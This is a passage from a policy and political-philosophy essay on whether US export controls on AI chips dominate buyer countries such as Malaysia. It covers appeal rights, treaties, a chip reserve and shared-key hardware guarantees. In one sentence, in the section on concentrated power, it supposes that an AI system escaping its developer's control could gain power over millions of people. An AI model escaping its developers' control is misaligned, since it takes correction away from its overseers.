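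### What one country could do alone

A supplier state could grant many of these rights by changing its own law. That would be enough for the minimum standard, which requires effective and publicly known rules. The full standard, an equal share of control, requires more of most of the same rights:

| Right | Minimum | Full standard |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | To the exporter and buyer before a refusal | Also to the buyer's government, and before new rules take effect |
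| Reasons | Written, and based on published criteria | Must also apply equally to the supplier state's own companies |
| Evidence | A summary the buyer can answer | Also a cleared advocate who sees the rest |
| Hearing | A written case from the buyer | An oral hearing when facts are in dispute, open to the buyer's government |
| Decision-maker | An independent court in the supplier state | A panel that the supplier state cannot dismiss or disable |
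| Power to reverse | Over single decisions | Also over rules, when affected states challenge them together |
| Deadlines | For every step, with late cases going to the court | The same, with late cases going to the panel |
| Interim supply | Not required | Limited capacity that the provider can cut off |
| Compensation | Not required | For clear errors |

If supplier states had to drop part of the full standard, they should drop compensation first, because a buyer whose appeal ends within six months, and who has some computing power in the meantime, loses much less from a bad refusal. The states' right to challenge rules should be the last part dropped, since without it even a perfectly fair panel could do no more than apply the November rule correctly.

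Even the minimum would let an American judge stop BIS from treating the company as a smuggler because its name resembles a smuggler's, which courts probably cannot do now. But Congress could repeal that protection, and Malaysians would have no vote on it.

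## What could bind the supplier states?

In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the court's jurisdiction and paid nothing. Pettit uses the episode to illustrate how a powerful state can disregard an international body.

The United States began withdrawing from the court's jurisdiction before it lost the case. *Nicaragua Shall Not Be the Patrimony of Imperialists* recounts that American operatives mined several harbours and attacked shipping in Nicaraguan waters in 1983 and 1984. Nicaragua sued in April 1984. When the court decided that November that it could hear the case, the United States stopped taking part, and in October 1985 it announced that it would no longer accept the court's general jurisdiction. After the judgment, Nicaragua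 asked the UN Security Council to enforce it, and the United States vetoed the resolution. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, on better terms with Washington, dropped the claim for compensation.

The review panel proposed for the Malaysian case could end the same way. The United States could not dismiss the panel's members, but it could leave the agreement that created the panel, or ignore an order to grant the licence. Probably no arrangement could rule this out. But Pettit thinks a power to interfere is greatest when its holder loses nothing by using it, so it matters how much a supplier could be made to lose by escaping, and how long escaping could be made to take.

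### Statutes and treaties

Congress could pass a statute that met the minimum standard, with listed grounds for refusal and ordinary court review. If BIS ignored it, American companies would sue and American judges would order BIS to comply. Few administrations would want to defy their own courts in a dispute about 1,000 chips.

Congress could still repeal the statute, and a president might be able to bypass it without Congress. The main export control statute lapsed in August 2001, and until Congress passed a new one in 2018, presidents kept the regulations in force under an emergency powers law, renewing the emergency every year. A statute meant to protect buyers would have to stop presidents from using emergency powers this way, and it still would not give Malaysians a say in the controls.

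A treaty could give the buyers' governments a voice. It might fix the criteria for refusing a sale in advance, for example by allowing refusal only if there was evidence that the buyer would divert the chips, or if the order was large enough to train a leading model. The members would also need a voting rule for changing the criteria. Suppose they hold 20 votes and a change needs 15. A state with six votes could block any change alone, but a state with two could not. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider this kind of voting for rules built into AI chips. They expect major states to hold out for enough votes to block changes, because the others could otherwise pass a rule aimed at one of them, such as one that slowed down a type of chip that only that country used much.

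A rule with a sunset date expires unless the members renew it, so who gains from a deadlock depends on which rules have one. If restrictions expire, a supplier that wants to keep them has to persuade the buyers, but if permissions expire, it only has to wait. A treaty that protected buyers would put the sunset date on restrictions like the November rule. A group of buyers could then let a good safety rule lapse by refusing to renew it, so limits on the largest orders should probably stay in force until the members agree on a replacement.

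A state can escape a treaty by withdrawing from it. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States was withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, without asking Congress to vote. Congress can also override a treaty in American courts by passing a later law that conflicts with it. A longer notice period would help. If the United States had to give three years' notice and honour its existing commitments meanwhile, the Malaysian company could earn back most of the cost of its chips before the protection ended.

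Wood (2015), in *Republican International Relations*, doubts that a treaty with free exit could ever be enough to prevent domination. He imagines a league of nations, of the kind Kant proposed, in which every member wants to avoid dominating the others and behaves perfectly. Since any member may leave and none may coerce another, each still depends on the others' goodwill, much as a slave depends on a lenient master. Wood concludes that republicans must work towards a global state. His view seems too strict for a treaty that requires long notice before leaving. A lenient master can change his mind and act on it tonight, whereas a supplier that respected a three-year notice period would have to wait. But a supplier could also break the treaty without giving notice, and then the buyers would need some protection other than law.

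### Lessons from a uranium bank

Countries with nuclear power stations have a similar problem, because only a few states can enrich uranium for fuel. A country that fears a cut-off might build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for bombs. To give countries less reason to build one, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set up a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Oskemen, Kazakhstan.

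The reserve filled up in late 2019. It holds about 90 tonnes in 60 cylinders, enough for one full load of fuel for a large reactor, which could power a big city for about three years. Its donors, who gave $150 million in total, included the Nuclear Threat Initiative (an American non-profit organisation), the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan.

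A country can buy from the reserve if it meets these conditions:

- an exceptional disruption has cut off its supply, and it cannot get fuel from the market or from another state;
- the IAEA has found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and the agency's Board of Governors is not considering any problem with its safeguards;
- it has an agreement in force that puts all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards.

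The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request meets the conditions, and the requesting country pays the market price in advance. No state has a formal veto, though a supplier might be able to obstruct a request by raising a safeguards problem with the Board. No country appears to have used the reserve, but it can still be useful, because a supplier gains less by threatening a cut-off when the customer has another source.

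A chip reserve could copy the ownership by an international body, the published conditions and the decision by an official who does not work for a supplier. It could not copy the storage. Uranium can sit in a sealed cylinder for decades, but AI chips lose much of their value within a few years. Suppose a reserve bought 10,000 chips at $30,000 each and they were useful for five years:

10,000 × $30,000 ÷ 5 years = $60 million a year

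At that rate, stored chips would lose as much value in two and a half years as the donors gave to the uranium reserve.

It would be better to run the chips in a working data centre. In normal times the reserve would rent out its capacity and use the income to buy newer chips. During a cut-off, it would give priority to hospitals and other essential users in the affected country, who could connect over the internet, so the chips would not have to be shipped. It could also supply companies while they appealed against a refusal. At 300 chips each, 10,000 chips would be enough for 33 such companies, but not for a developer that wanted to train a leading model or for the whole economy of a country like Malaysia.

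The reserve's chips would still be products of American technology, so the reserve would need a standing US licence covering every release made under the agreed conditions. The United States could revoke that licence, but this would block a shared facility that many countries, including some US allies, relied on, which is a bigger diplomatic step than refusing one company. It could also abandon the arrangement more quietly, by no longer selling the reserve new chips and letting the old ones become obsolete.

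### Who holds the switch?

Buyers could be much worse off if each chip contained a mechanism that required a regulator to keep renewing its digital licence. The United States could then stop the Malaysian company's chips a year after delivery. At present, BIS's power over a buyer is greatest before the chips leave the exporter.

Vipra points out in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* that the American government could impose such mechanisms on its own by making them a condition of export. Nobody abroad could then verify that the government had no secret way into the chips, or that it was not making unmonitored chips for itself. Vipra also expects "function creep", in which governments extend a tool beyond its original purpose. For example, police might adopt facial recognition to find missing children and end up using it for mass surveillance.

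*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that several states would control together. It is a tamper-proof case containing the AI chip and a second processor, which can monitor everything that goes into or out of the chip. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its secret keys. The second processor can confirm a claim about the chip's work, such as that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing anything else. It can also enforce rules, for instance by blocking the training of a very large model that has not passed a safety test.

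Changing those rules would take digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but any device can check. In the simplest version that Aarne and Petrie think would work:

1. A few major states or blocs, called approvers, each hold a key.
2. A new rule takes effect only if all the approvers sign it.
3. Each set of rules expires after a fixed period, such as three months, so that owners cannot keep using an old set.
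4. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority of them can extend the old ones.

Without the last step, any approver could shut down every chip by refusing to sign. Even with it, two of the three approvers could threaten to withhold an extension unless the third gave them what they wanted.

Countries like Malaysia would probably not be approvers on their own, but Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of smaller states could hold one key jointly. If the five countries named in the November rule shared a key, the United States could not add a restriction to their chips without their agreement. This would give them a real share in control, but also a veto over new safety rules, which could then be no stricter than the most lenient approver allowed.

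Licences for individual chips raise a different problem, because the number of signatures needed to keep a chip running determines how easily one state can stop it. Suppose three states each have a 10% chance of wrongly refusing to renew the Malaysian company's licence, and decide independently. If the chips need all three signatures, the chance that they stop is:

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

If any one signature is enough, the chips stop only if all three states refuse, and the chance falls to 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Aarne and Petrie favour this arrangement as a protection against abuse. But it also means that one friendly government could keep a smuggler's chips running.

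They also think a device that only verified claims would give governments no significant new power, since an owner could always decline to answer. This seems too optimistic, because if BIS could demand proof from a company and block its next chip order whenever it declined, the company would be under what Pettit calls invigilation.

Aarne and Petrie have a better answer to Vipra's worry about secret back doors. Rival blocs could each build a processor for the same device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors from several countries could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in every thousand, and a supplier had tampered with all 1,000 chips bound for the Malaysian company, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With the double processor, though, either bloc might be able to stop the chips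 by making its own processor malfunction.

Shared signatures would protect chips that a buyer already has, but they could not make anyone ship more. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing chips without the device. Malaysia could not do this, so the mechanism would bind buyers more tightly than the strongest suppliers.

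The technology was also far from ready when its designers described it in April 2025. Nvidia's chips could already encrypt data while processing it and prove some facts about their own settings, but not yet for jobs spread across many chips, such as training a large model. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of the full device was feasible, but expected strong physical security and verification to take several years. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out possible routes, from software changes on existing chips to custom hardware. Governments negotiating in 2027 could fund this work, but they could not sensibly make an agreement depend on it.

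### Coalitions and counter-threats

Pettit advises weaker states to band together, and the five countries in the November rule have something to withhold. Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel, and Thailand makes many of its hard drives. Their most useful assets may be land and electricity, because American cloud companies want to build data centres in the region. The governments could jointly refuse new building permits to American-owned data centres until the November rule's exemption covered everyone.

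The United States could break such a coalition by offering one member an exemption. Ronzoni compares solidarity between peoples to solidarity among strikers, who act together because they share a problem that none can solve alone. Strikes often collapse when some workers get a better offer, and Singapore, which has much closer ties to Washington than Indonesia does, might well accept an exemption. The coalition would be more likely to hold if its members agreed beforehand that any exemption offered to one had to go to all.

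Building chips at home takes longer and helps less than it might seem. In March 2025 Malaysia agreed to pay the British chip designer Arm $250 million over ten years for designs and training. But a Malaysian design would still need a factory, and any factory that could make a rival to the H200 would probably use American tools. Vipra notes that India, China and the EU have been supporting RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions that software gives to a processor, to reduce their dependence on licensed designs. However, an open standard does not remove the need for such a factory.

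The European Union has a legal procedure for retaliating against economic coercion. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, applies when a country restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, in order to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The European Commission investigates, and the member states decide by qualified majority whether there is coercion. If talks then fail, the Commission can restrict imports, exports, investment or access to public contracts. A threat to cut off the Netherlands' supply of chips unless it changed its tax laws would be a clear case, but a refusal to supply chips based on evidence of smuggling would not. No single member state can block the procedure, but a supplier could still escape it by persuading enough of them that retaliation would cost too much.

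China's rare earth controls, which helped it win the trade truce of November 2025, are the most successful counter-threat so far. But this kind of leverage shrinks as the other side finds new suppliers. In July 2025, the American government bought a stake in the owner of the country's only large rare earth mine.

The truce meets part of Pettit's 1997 test, because American officials now have to take account of Chinese interests. But each government can still harm the other whenever it is willing to accept the consequences, and neither has any say in the other's decision. This stalemate protects only those who can make threats.

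Wood argues that matching power with power could never free everyone, because it would require breaking up the largest states, whose people would then suffer domination themselves. Even a country safe from invasion could face economic pressure. These are good reasons to think counter-threats can't replace shared rules, though counter-threats may still be needed to get those rules. For example, the Security Council gave people on its terrorist list a serious way to appeal only after European courts could obstruct its sanctions.

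### A body strong enough to dominate

If the states created a body that could make the United States supply chips, it would need the power to override the world's strongest government, and it could presumably override Malaysia's more easily. If it also held the keys to every advanced chip, a majority of its members could close any country's data centres.

Ronzoni's 2017 essay *Three Desiderata in Tension* concerns the general form of this problem. Ronzoni wants global institutions to protect states without taking over their powers, which is already hard. The institutions must also be simple and close enough for citizens to keep watch on them. A single world authority would be too remote for this, and a tangle of overlapping bodies would be too complicated, because few people could work out who had decided what.

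Wood is less worried about a global state, because he thinks it could grant every country equal rights and let each one contest its decisions. Ronzoni prefers that peoples govern together on the matters that threaten their freedom and govern themselves on everything else.

For chips, this suggests giving the international body narrow powers and dividing them. The review panel could lift a restriction but not impose one. The reserve could supply computing power but not decide who deserved an export licence. Neither should hold keys that could disable chips elsewhere. Companies would then have no new master to please, but the body could not force a determined supplier to ship anything. A weak body still seems better than a strong one, because buyers could supplement it with their own leverage, whereas they would have little defence against a strong body that turned against them.

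### What suppliers might accept

The constraints differ mainly in how long they would delay a supplier that wanted to escape.

| Constraint | What the supplier loses by breaking it | How long escape takes |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Lawsuits brought by its own companies | Until the legislature amends it |
| Treaty with three years' notice | Inspections and other benefits from members | Three years, or no time if it ignores the notice period |
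| Working chip reserve | Goodwill of every country that relies on it | A few years, as the chips age |
| Shared keys | Foreign trust in its chips | Years, while it builds up a stock of chips without the device |
| Coalition or counter-threat | Goods, permits or markets that others withhold | Until it finds substitutes or splits the coalition |

The most feasible combination is a statute, a treaty with a long notice period, and a modest reserve, backed by a coalition of buyers to deter the United States from leaving the treaty. The statute would handle ordinary mistakes. The treaty would let buyers help set the criteria, and the reserve would keep essential services running if the United States broke the treaty without notice. Shared keys could be added later, but only for conditions on chips already delivered. Together, these measures would reduce American power over buyers but not end it,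 because the United States could still leave after three years.

The United States has little reason to accept even this much out of kindness. Aarne and Petrie offer a model of why a powerful state might keep an agreement on AI. Two rivals can either cooperate, which is worth 1 to each, or race for dominance, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Neither gains by breaking the agreement first if:

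value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × first mover's chance of winning < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the agreement holds as long as the first mover's chance of winning is below about 74%. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to about 56%, so even a small head start would tempt a state to race. The model could explain why the United States and China would restrain each other, but it does not include Malaysia, and the two countries could keep the agreement while continuing to dictate terms to everyone else.

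Buyers have to offer something of their own, probably most usefully help with enforcement. American officials cannot freely inspect data centres in Malaysia or search warehouses in Indonesia. Indonesian officials found the empty server racks at Megaspeed's subsidiary. The five governments could offer a shared register of chips and regular inspections in exchange for agreed criteria and an end to the exemption based on nationality. That would give American officials better information about smuggling than threats of import restrictions are likely to produce. Chip companies would benefit too, because every sudden change in the rules gives foreign customers a reason to consider Huawei.

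A state may also accept limits on its power if it does not know whether it will be giving or taking orders, as Aarne and Petrie suggest about voting rules. Under an agreement about chips alone, the United States would know it was giving them. If the agreement also covered rare earths, the United States could be in either position, because American factories depend on Chinese licences in much the way that Malaysian data centres depend on American ones. The same requirements to give notice, state reasons and allow appeals would then protect American buyers from China.

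This larger bargain is unlikely soon because both governments have used their controls so freely. But an exchange of inspections for agreed criteria could begin with the five countries and BIS before the November rule's comment period ends in January 2027. It would be a first test of whether the United States will bind itself to anything.

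## Does the danger from AI justify leaving the power unchecked?

Republicans have never thought that a weak government is the best protection against domination. If the police left a town, local gangs could do as they liked to its people. Pettit holds that a state's first task is to pass laws that reduce the power some people have over others, such as employers over workers. A defender of compute oversight can argue on the same grounds that companies and governments with dangerous AI may come to hold unchecked power over everyone else, so there might be more domination in the world if supplier states gave up their control of chips.

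### Who would hold the power instead?

Hamilton argues that AI companies already dominate people, partly because they and their algorithms can influence elections without being properly accountable. Events in 2026 add to this worry. When Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in June instead of restricting them to US citizens, Americans lost access because of a private company's decision. Three American companies hold most of the world cloud market, so a few company boards could make many such decisions. And if the allegations against Megaspeed are true, a company can move billions of dollars' worth of chips to developers that no outside regulator is watching.

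These cases are better evidence of concentrated power than of catastrophe, which is still partly a forecast, though a serious one. A developer whose model could shut down other countries' hospitals and power grids would have the kind of power over millions of people that republicans fear, even if it never used the model that way. An AI system that escaped its developer's control might have the same power.

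The people at risk may have nobody to complain to except a supplier state. Pettit points out that people can sometimes rightly complain to a bystander who did nothing wrong but can fix the problem. He is thinking of a state and its own citizens. Still, Malaysians threatened by a foreign developer could reasonably complain to the United States if it could have stopped that developer but had given up the means to do so.

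This is a good argument that somebody should be able to refuse chips to dangerous developers. It supports much less of the present system, because the strongest models are American and export controls do little to restrict what their developers do at home. If the controls hold back foreign rivals, American developers may end up with more power over everyone else. A republican who wanted governments to restrain private power would also want rules for American developers, which O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes. Sastry and colleagues warn that some narrow models may be dangerous without needing much computing power, and chip controls would miss those.

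### Domination to prevent domination

Pettit thinks that dominating a state is always bad in one respect but the benefits can outweigh this. According to Gädeke, Pettit has in mind states that serve only a few of their members or that dominate people abroad. An outsider who controlled such a government might leave its victims freer. Laborde and Ronzoni accept a similar exception for failed states and oppressive regimes, if infringing one state's freedom is necessary to minimise domination overall. Gädeke calls this the compensatory argument.

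The exception applies most naturally to a government that is building dangerous AI to use against others. It fits Malaysia badly, because Malaysia's government is neither failed nor, on most views, oppressive, and the officials in the Malaysian case are worried about what someone other than that government might do with the chips. To cover Malaysia, the exception would have to extend to innocent people whose country happens to lie on a smuggling route.

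The argument also requires someone to weigh one kind of domination against another. Suppose that American control of chips lowers by one in 10,000 the chance that somebody will come to dominate all 8 billion people on Earth. Suppose also that the November rule dominates the roughly 600 million people in the five countries it names, but that this is only a thousandth as bad for each of them as complete domination would be:

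domination prevented: 8 billion ÷ 10,000 = 800,000 people's worth

domination imposed: 600 million ÷ 1,000 = 600,000 people's worth

On these invented figures, the rule is justified. If it lowered the chance by only one in 20,000, the first number would fall to 400,000 and the rule would not be justified. Nobody can estimate such chances precisely enough to tell the two cases apart, so whoever chooses the estimate effectively decides whether the rule is justified.

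Gädeke's main objection is that a powerful state is already in a dominating position if it decides by itself that the exception applies. The others depend on its judgement whether it interferes or holds back, and whether its reasons are good or bad. A moral justification cannot turn arbitrary power into controlled power. Gädeke also thinks the argument treats domination as something a state can use once and then give up. Domination is a lasting relationship, and its effects are harder to predict than those of a single refusal. For instance, outside pressure on a bad government may strengthen the local elites who are oppressing people.

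A defender can reply that although Gädeke has shown the power would still be dominating, it could also be the least bad choice available. If the only alternative were to let anyone buy any number of chips, many people would accept some American domination to avoid it, and they might be right. Gädeke allows interference only within shared institutions, and so faces the harder question of what a supplier state should do before those institutions exist.

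### Would an independent finding of danger help?

The United States could let someone else judge the danger. Suppose 30 governments appoint a panel of scientists, and it finds that models trained on more than 20,000 advanced chips could enable a small group to cause a pandemic. How far this would answer Gädeke depends on what the finding allows officials to do.

If American officials can cite the finding when it suits them and ignore it when it doesn't, it gives them a better reason for refusing chips but doesn't reduce their power. A rule that let them refuse an order on safety grounds only when the panel had found a danger of that kind would stop them from inventing or exaggerating one. That would limit their power if they could not repeal the rule alone, though they would still choose which buyers to suspect.

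Meeting Gädeke's objection fully would require giving the affected countries an equal part in appointing the scientists and a way to challenge their findings. Someone other than the United States would also have to decide whether a finding covered a particular order. States that made these changes would have built most of the shared institution that Gädeke asks for. Refusing chips under its rules would be interference without domination, so the compensatory argument would be unnecessary.

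Even a correct finding might not justify the refusal in the Malaysian case. A smuggler would need to divert 20 orders of 1,000 chips to reach 20,000, so the finding would support a chip register and inspections of every buyer more clearly than refusing one order. Sastry and colleagues recommend using chip controls only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs. An independent panel would be well placed to identify those risks, but it could not tell BIS whether this company was honest.

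### Is there time to listen?

The compensatory argument compares American control of chips with no control. But the critics could accept control if the people under it could contest it. To justify leaving the power *unchecked*, a defender has to show that letting people contest it would make everyone less safe. Defenders usually argue that officials must act fast, that their evidence is secret, and that hostile governments would abuse any rights they had.

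Smith (2013), in *A Leap into Darkness*, gives an example relevant to decisions that must be made quickly. People sleep in a fortified building whose only door opens when someone in a sealed office presses a button. In one version, the button-pusher makes everybody exercise before he will let them out. The exercise is good for them, but Smith thinks the button-pusher dominates them, and would even if he always opened the door without conditions. In another version, he watches for danger and opens the door only when it is safe, and the residents can vote to replace him. Smith considers them much freer in this version. They cannot argue with him about a danger before he decides, but he has to answer to them afterwards.

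Most chip decisions are not urgent, because the chips stay with the exporter while BIS decides. The need for speed is a better defence of how BIS introduced the November rule, because a long consultation might have encouraged smugglers to rush their orders through. But BIS could have frozen new shipments for 60 days while it consulted, which would have delayed honest buyers but kept smugglers from exploiting the warning.

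In a real emergency, officials could issue an order at once and defend it to an outside reviewer within 14 days, as under the panel proposed for the Malaysian case. This would preserve nearly all the safety benefit, because the order would take effect immediately. The main risk is that officials would need more than 14 days to gather their evidence and the reviewer would lift a justified order. That could be disastrous if the order had stopped a developer from publishing a dangerous model, since nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have copied it. The reviewer should therefore be able to extend such an order. Baseless orders would also harm customers for up to two weeks.

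Republics have long granted emergency powers for a limited time. According to an article in Public Seminar, classical republics justified dictators as a temporary wartime measure, meant to end with the return of ordinary liberties. The article argues that modern emergency powers also need periodic review. A Roman dictator normally served for six months at most, and the limit worked for centuries, until Sulla and then Julius Caesar held the office without it. In a milder case, American presidents kept export controls in force by repeatedly renewing a state of emergency. A time limit checks a power only if someone other than its holder decides whether to renew it.

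### Can anyone contest secret evidence?

Officials often have good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting an informant, but these apply only to evidence about particular buyers. The November rule's exemption for American-owned companies is public, and so are the arguments for and against it. The need for secrecy therefore doesn't justify preventing Malaysia from contesting the rule.

A reviewer and a security-cleared advocate for the buyer could examine the evidence behind individual refusals in private. But an advocate who has seen secret evidence generally cannot discuss it with the buyer. If the evidence includes a meeting in Shenzhen, the buyer may have an alibi that the advocate never learns of.

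Review might also reduce safety a little. Suppose BIS refuses 100 orders on secret evidence and is right about 90 of them. A reviewer who sees most of the evidence corrects eight of the ten mistakes but also wrongly overturns two good refusals, perhaps because an agency would not share its best source. If each order is for 1,000 chips, 2,000 chips go to dangerous buyers, and eight honest companies get the 8,000 chips they should have had. That risk seems acceptable when training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. If each order were for 20,000 chips, one wrongly overturned refusal could supply enough for a dangerous training run, so the reviewer should be much more reluctant to overturn refusals of very large orders.

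Oversight can also expose the buyer's secrets. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of sensitive commercial and strategic information among the risks of oversight. A data centre that has to give BIS its customer list is trusting a foreign government with information its American competitors would want. Privacy would be a reason to limit what BIS may collect and to let buyers object when it asks for too much.

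### What about hostile governments?

If China could appeal against chip controls, it might use the appeals to learn what American intelligence knows, or file hundreds of them to overload the system. If it could vote on individual orders, it might approve sales to its own front companies. These are strong reasons not to give a hostile government every right that a friendly one has.

But the rights carry different risks. China could receive the published reasons for a rule, object to it in writing, and ask the panel to check whether the United States was applying it to everyone, all without seeing secret evidence or voting on any order. If the number of challenges were limited, this restricted standing would keep most of the safety benefit. It would not give the Chinese people an equal share in control, so by Gädeke's standard the United States would still dominate them to some extent.

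Excluding rivals also creates safety risks. Sastry and colleagues worry that controls give countries an incentive to evade them or to build separate supply chains. If China had no say at all, it would have more reason to do both, and if it did, the supplier states would have less influence over the most dangerous projects there.

The Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders shows that a court can still work when one of its members acts in bad faith. Soviet prosecutors accused the Germans of the massacre at Katyn, where the Soviet secret police had shot thousands of Polish prisoners. The defence contested the charge, and the judges left it out of their verdict. Smith suggests that a body including the formerly occupied countries would have given the Poles a chance to object earlier. Wider participation might therefore have made the trial more accurate. However, a dispute about past crimes is easier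 to handle than one about a threat expected next month.

If the United States alone decides which governments are hostile, it can reduce any critic's rights by calling that critic hostile. The states could instead agree on a test of conduct, such as repeated proven diversion of chips, and let the panel apply it. But hostility cannot explain why Malaysia, Brazil and the other countries covered by the November rule have so few rights, because the United States does not treat them as enemies.

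### Justified but still dominating

Suppose American intelligence learns that a group planning a biological attack is about to receive chips through a Malaysian data centre, but not which data centre. BIS stops every shipment to Malaysia for 30 days. No panel exists yet, so nobody outside the American government can review the order. BIS is surely right to issue it, but the order is also an exercise of dominating power, because American officials alone decide when it begins and ends.

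Pettit's tough-luck test helps show what a panel would add. A decision can pass the test even if officials were hostile, as long as a fair system working properly would have produced it. If a panel with members from the buyer states upheld the order after a week, the Malaysian manager could reasonably call it bad luck. Without a panel, BIS might make the same decision, but there would be no fair system to produce it. The order would therefore be justified in both cases but dominating only without the panel.

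Smith treats Nuremberg as a justified case of domination. The Allies had complete power over occupied Germany and would have dominated it whatever they did with the Nazi leaders. They chose a trial over summary executions, allowed a defence and acquitted some of the accused. But they permitted no appeal, gave the defence no part in choosing the judges, and barred it from arguing that the Allies had done the same things. Smith thinks the trial was wrong in these respects at the time but has since become justified, or nearly so, because it helped create better international law.

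Unlike the Allies, who could not immediately have stopped dominating a country they had just conquered, the United States could agree to outside review of its chip rules within a year or two. The excuse that domination is unavoidable gets weaker the longer the United States delays.

Smith argues that people who do wrong for the sake of a better order have special duties. They must admit the wrong, limit the damage and, where they can, compensate those they have harmed. They must also accept that others are entitled to resent and oppose them. Smith is writing about revolutionaries, but the duties suit emergency chip controls quite well. BIS should say publicly that most Malaysian companies are not under suspicion, and let shipments to a data centre resume as soon as it has cleared that centre. It should not punish the Malaysian government for protesting.

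It should also compensate honest buyers for the delay, even if the order was correct, because in this emergency they have had no fair hearing and are bearing the cost of everyone else's safety. Once an independent panel can give them that hearing, compensation only for clear errors seems enough. By the invented figures used earlier, a 30-day delay would cost the company about $820,000. Having to pay such sums would also give officials a reason to end the order promptly.

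Smith's view that only success can justify such a wrong is harder to apply to safety measures than to Nuremberg, which left a body of law that people can examine. If BIS prevents an attack, there may be nothing to see, and officials could claim success for any restriction that no disaster followed. The steps the United States took to make the next emergency order reviewable would be a better sign of good faith. Malaysians would have some reason to believe that the unchecked power was temporary if the United States used the 30 days to negotiate a panel, but very little if it had renewed the order for a third year without proposing one.
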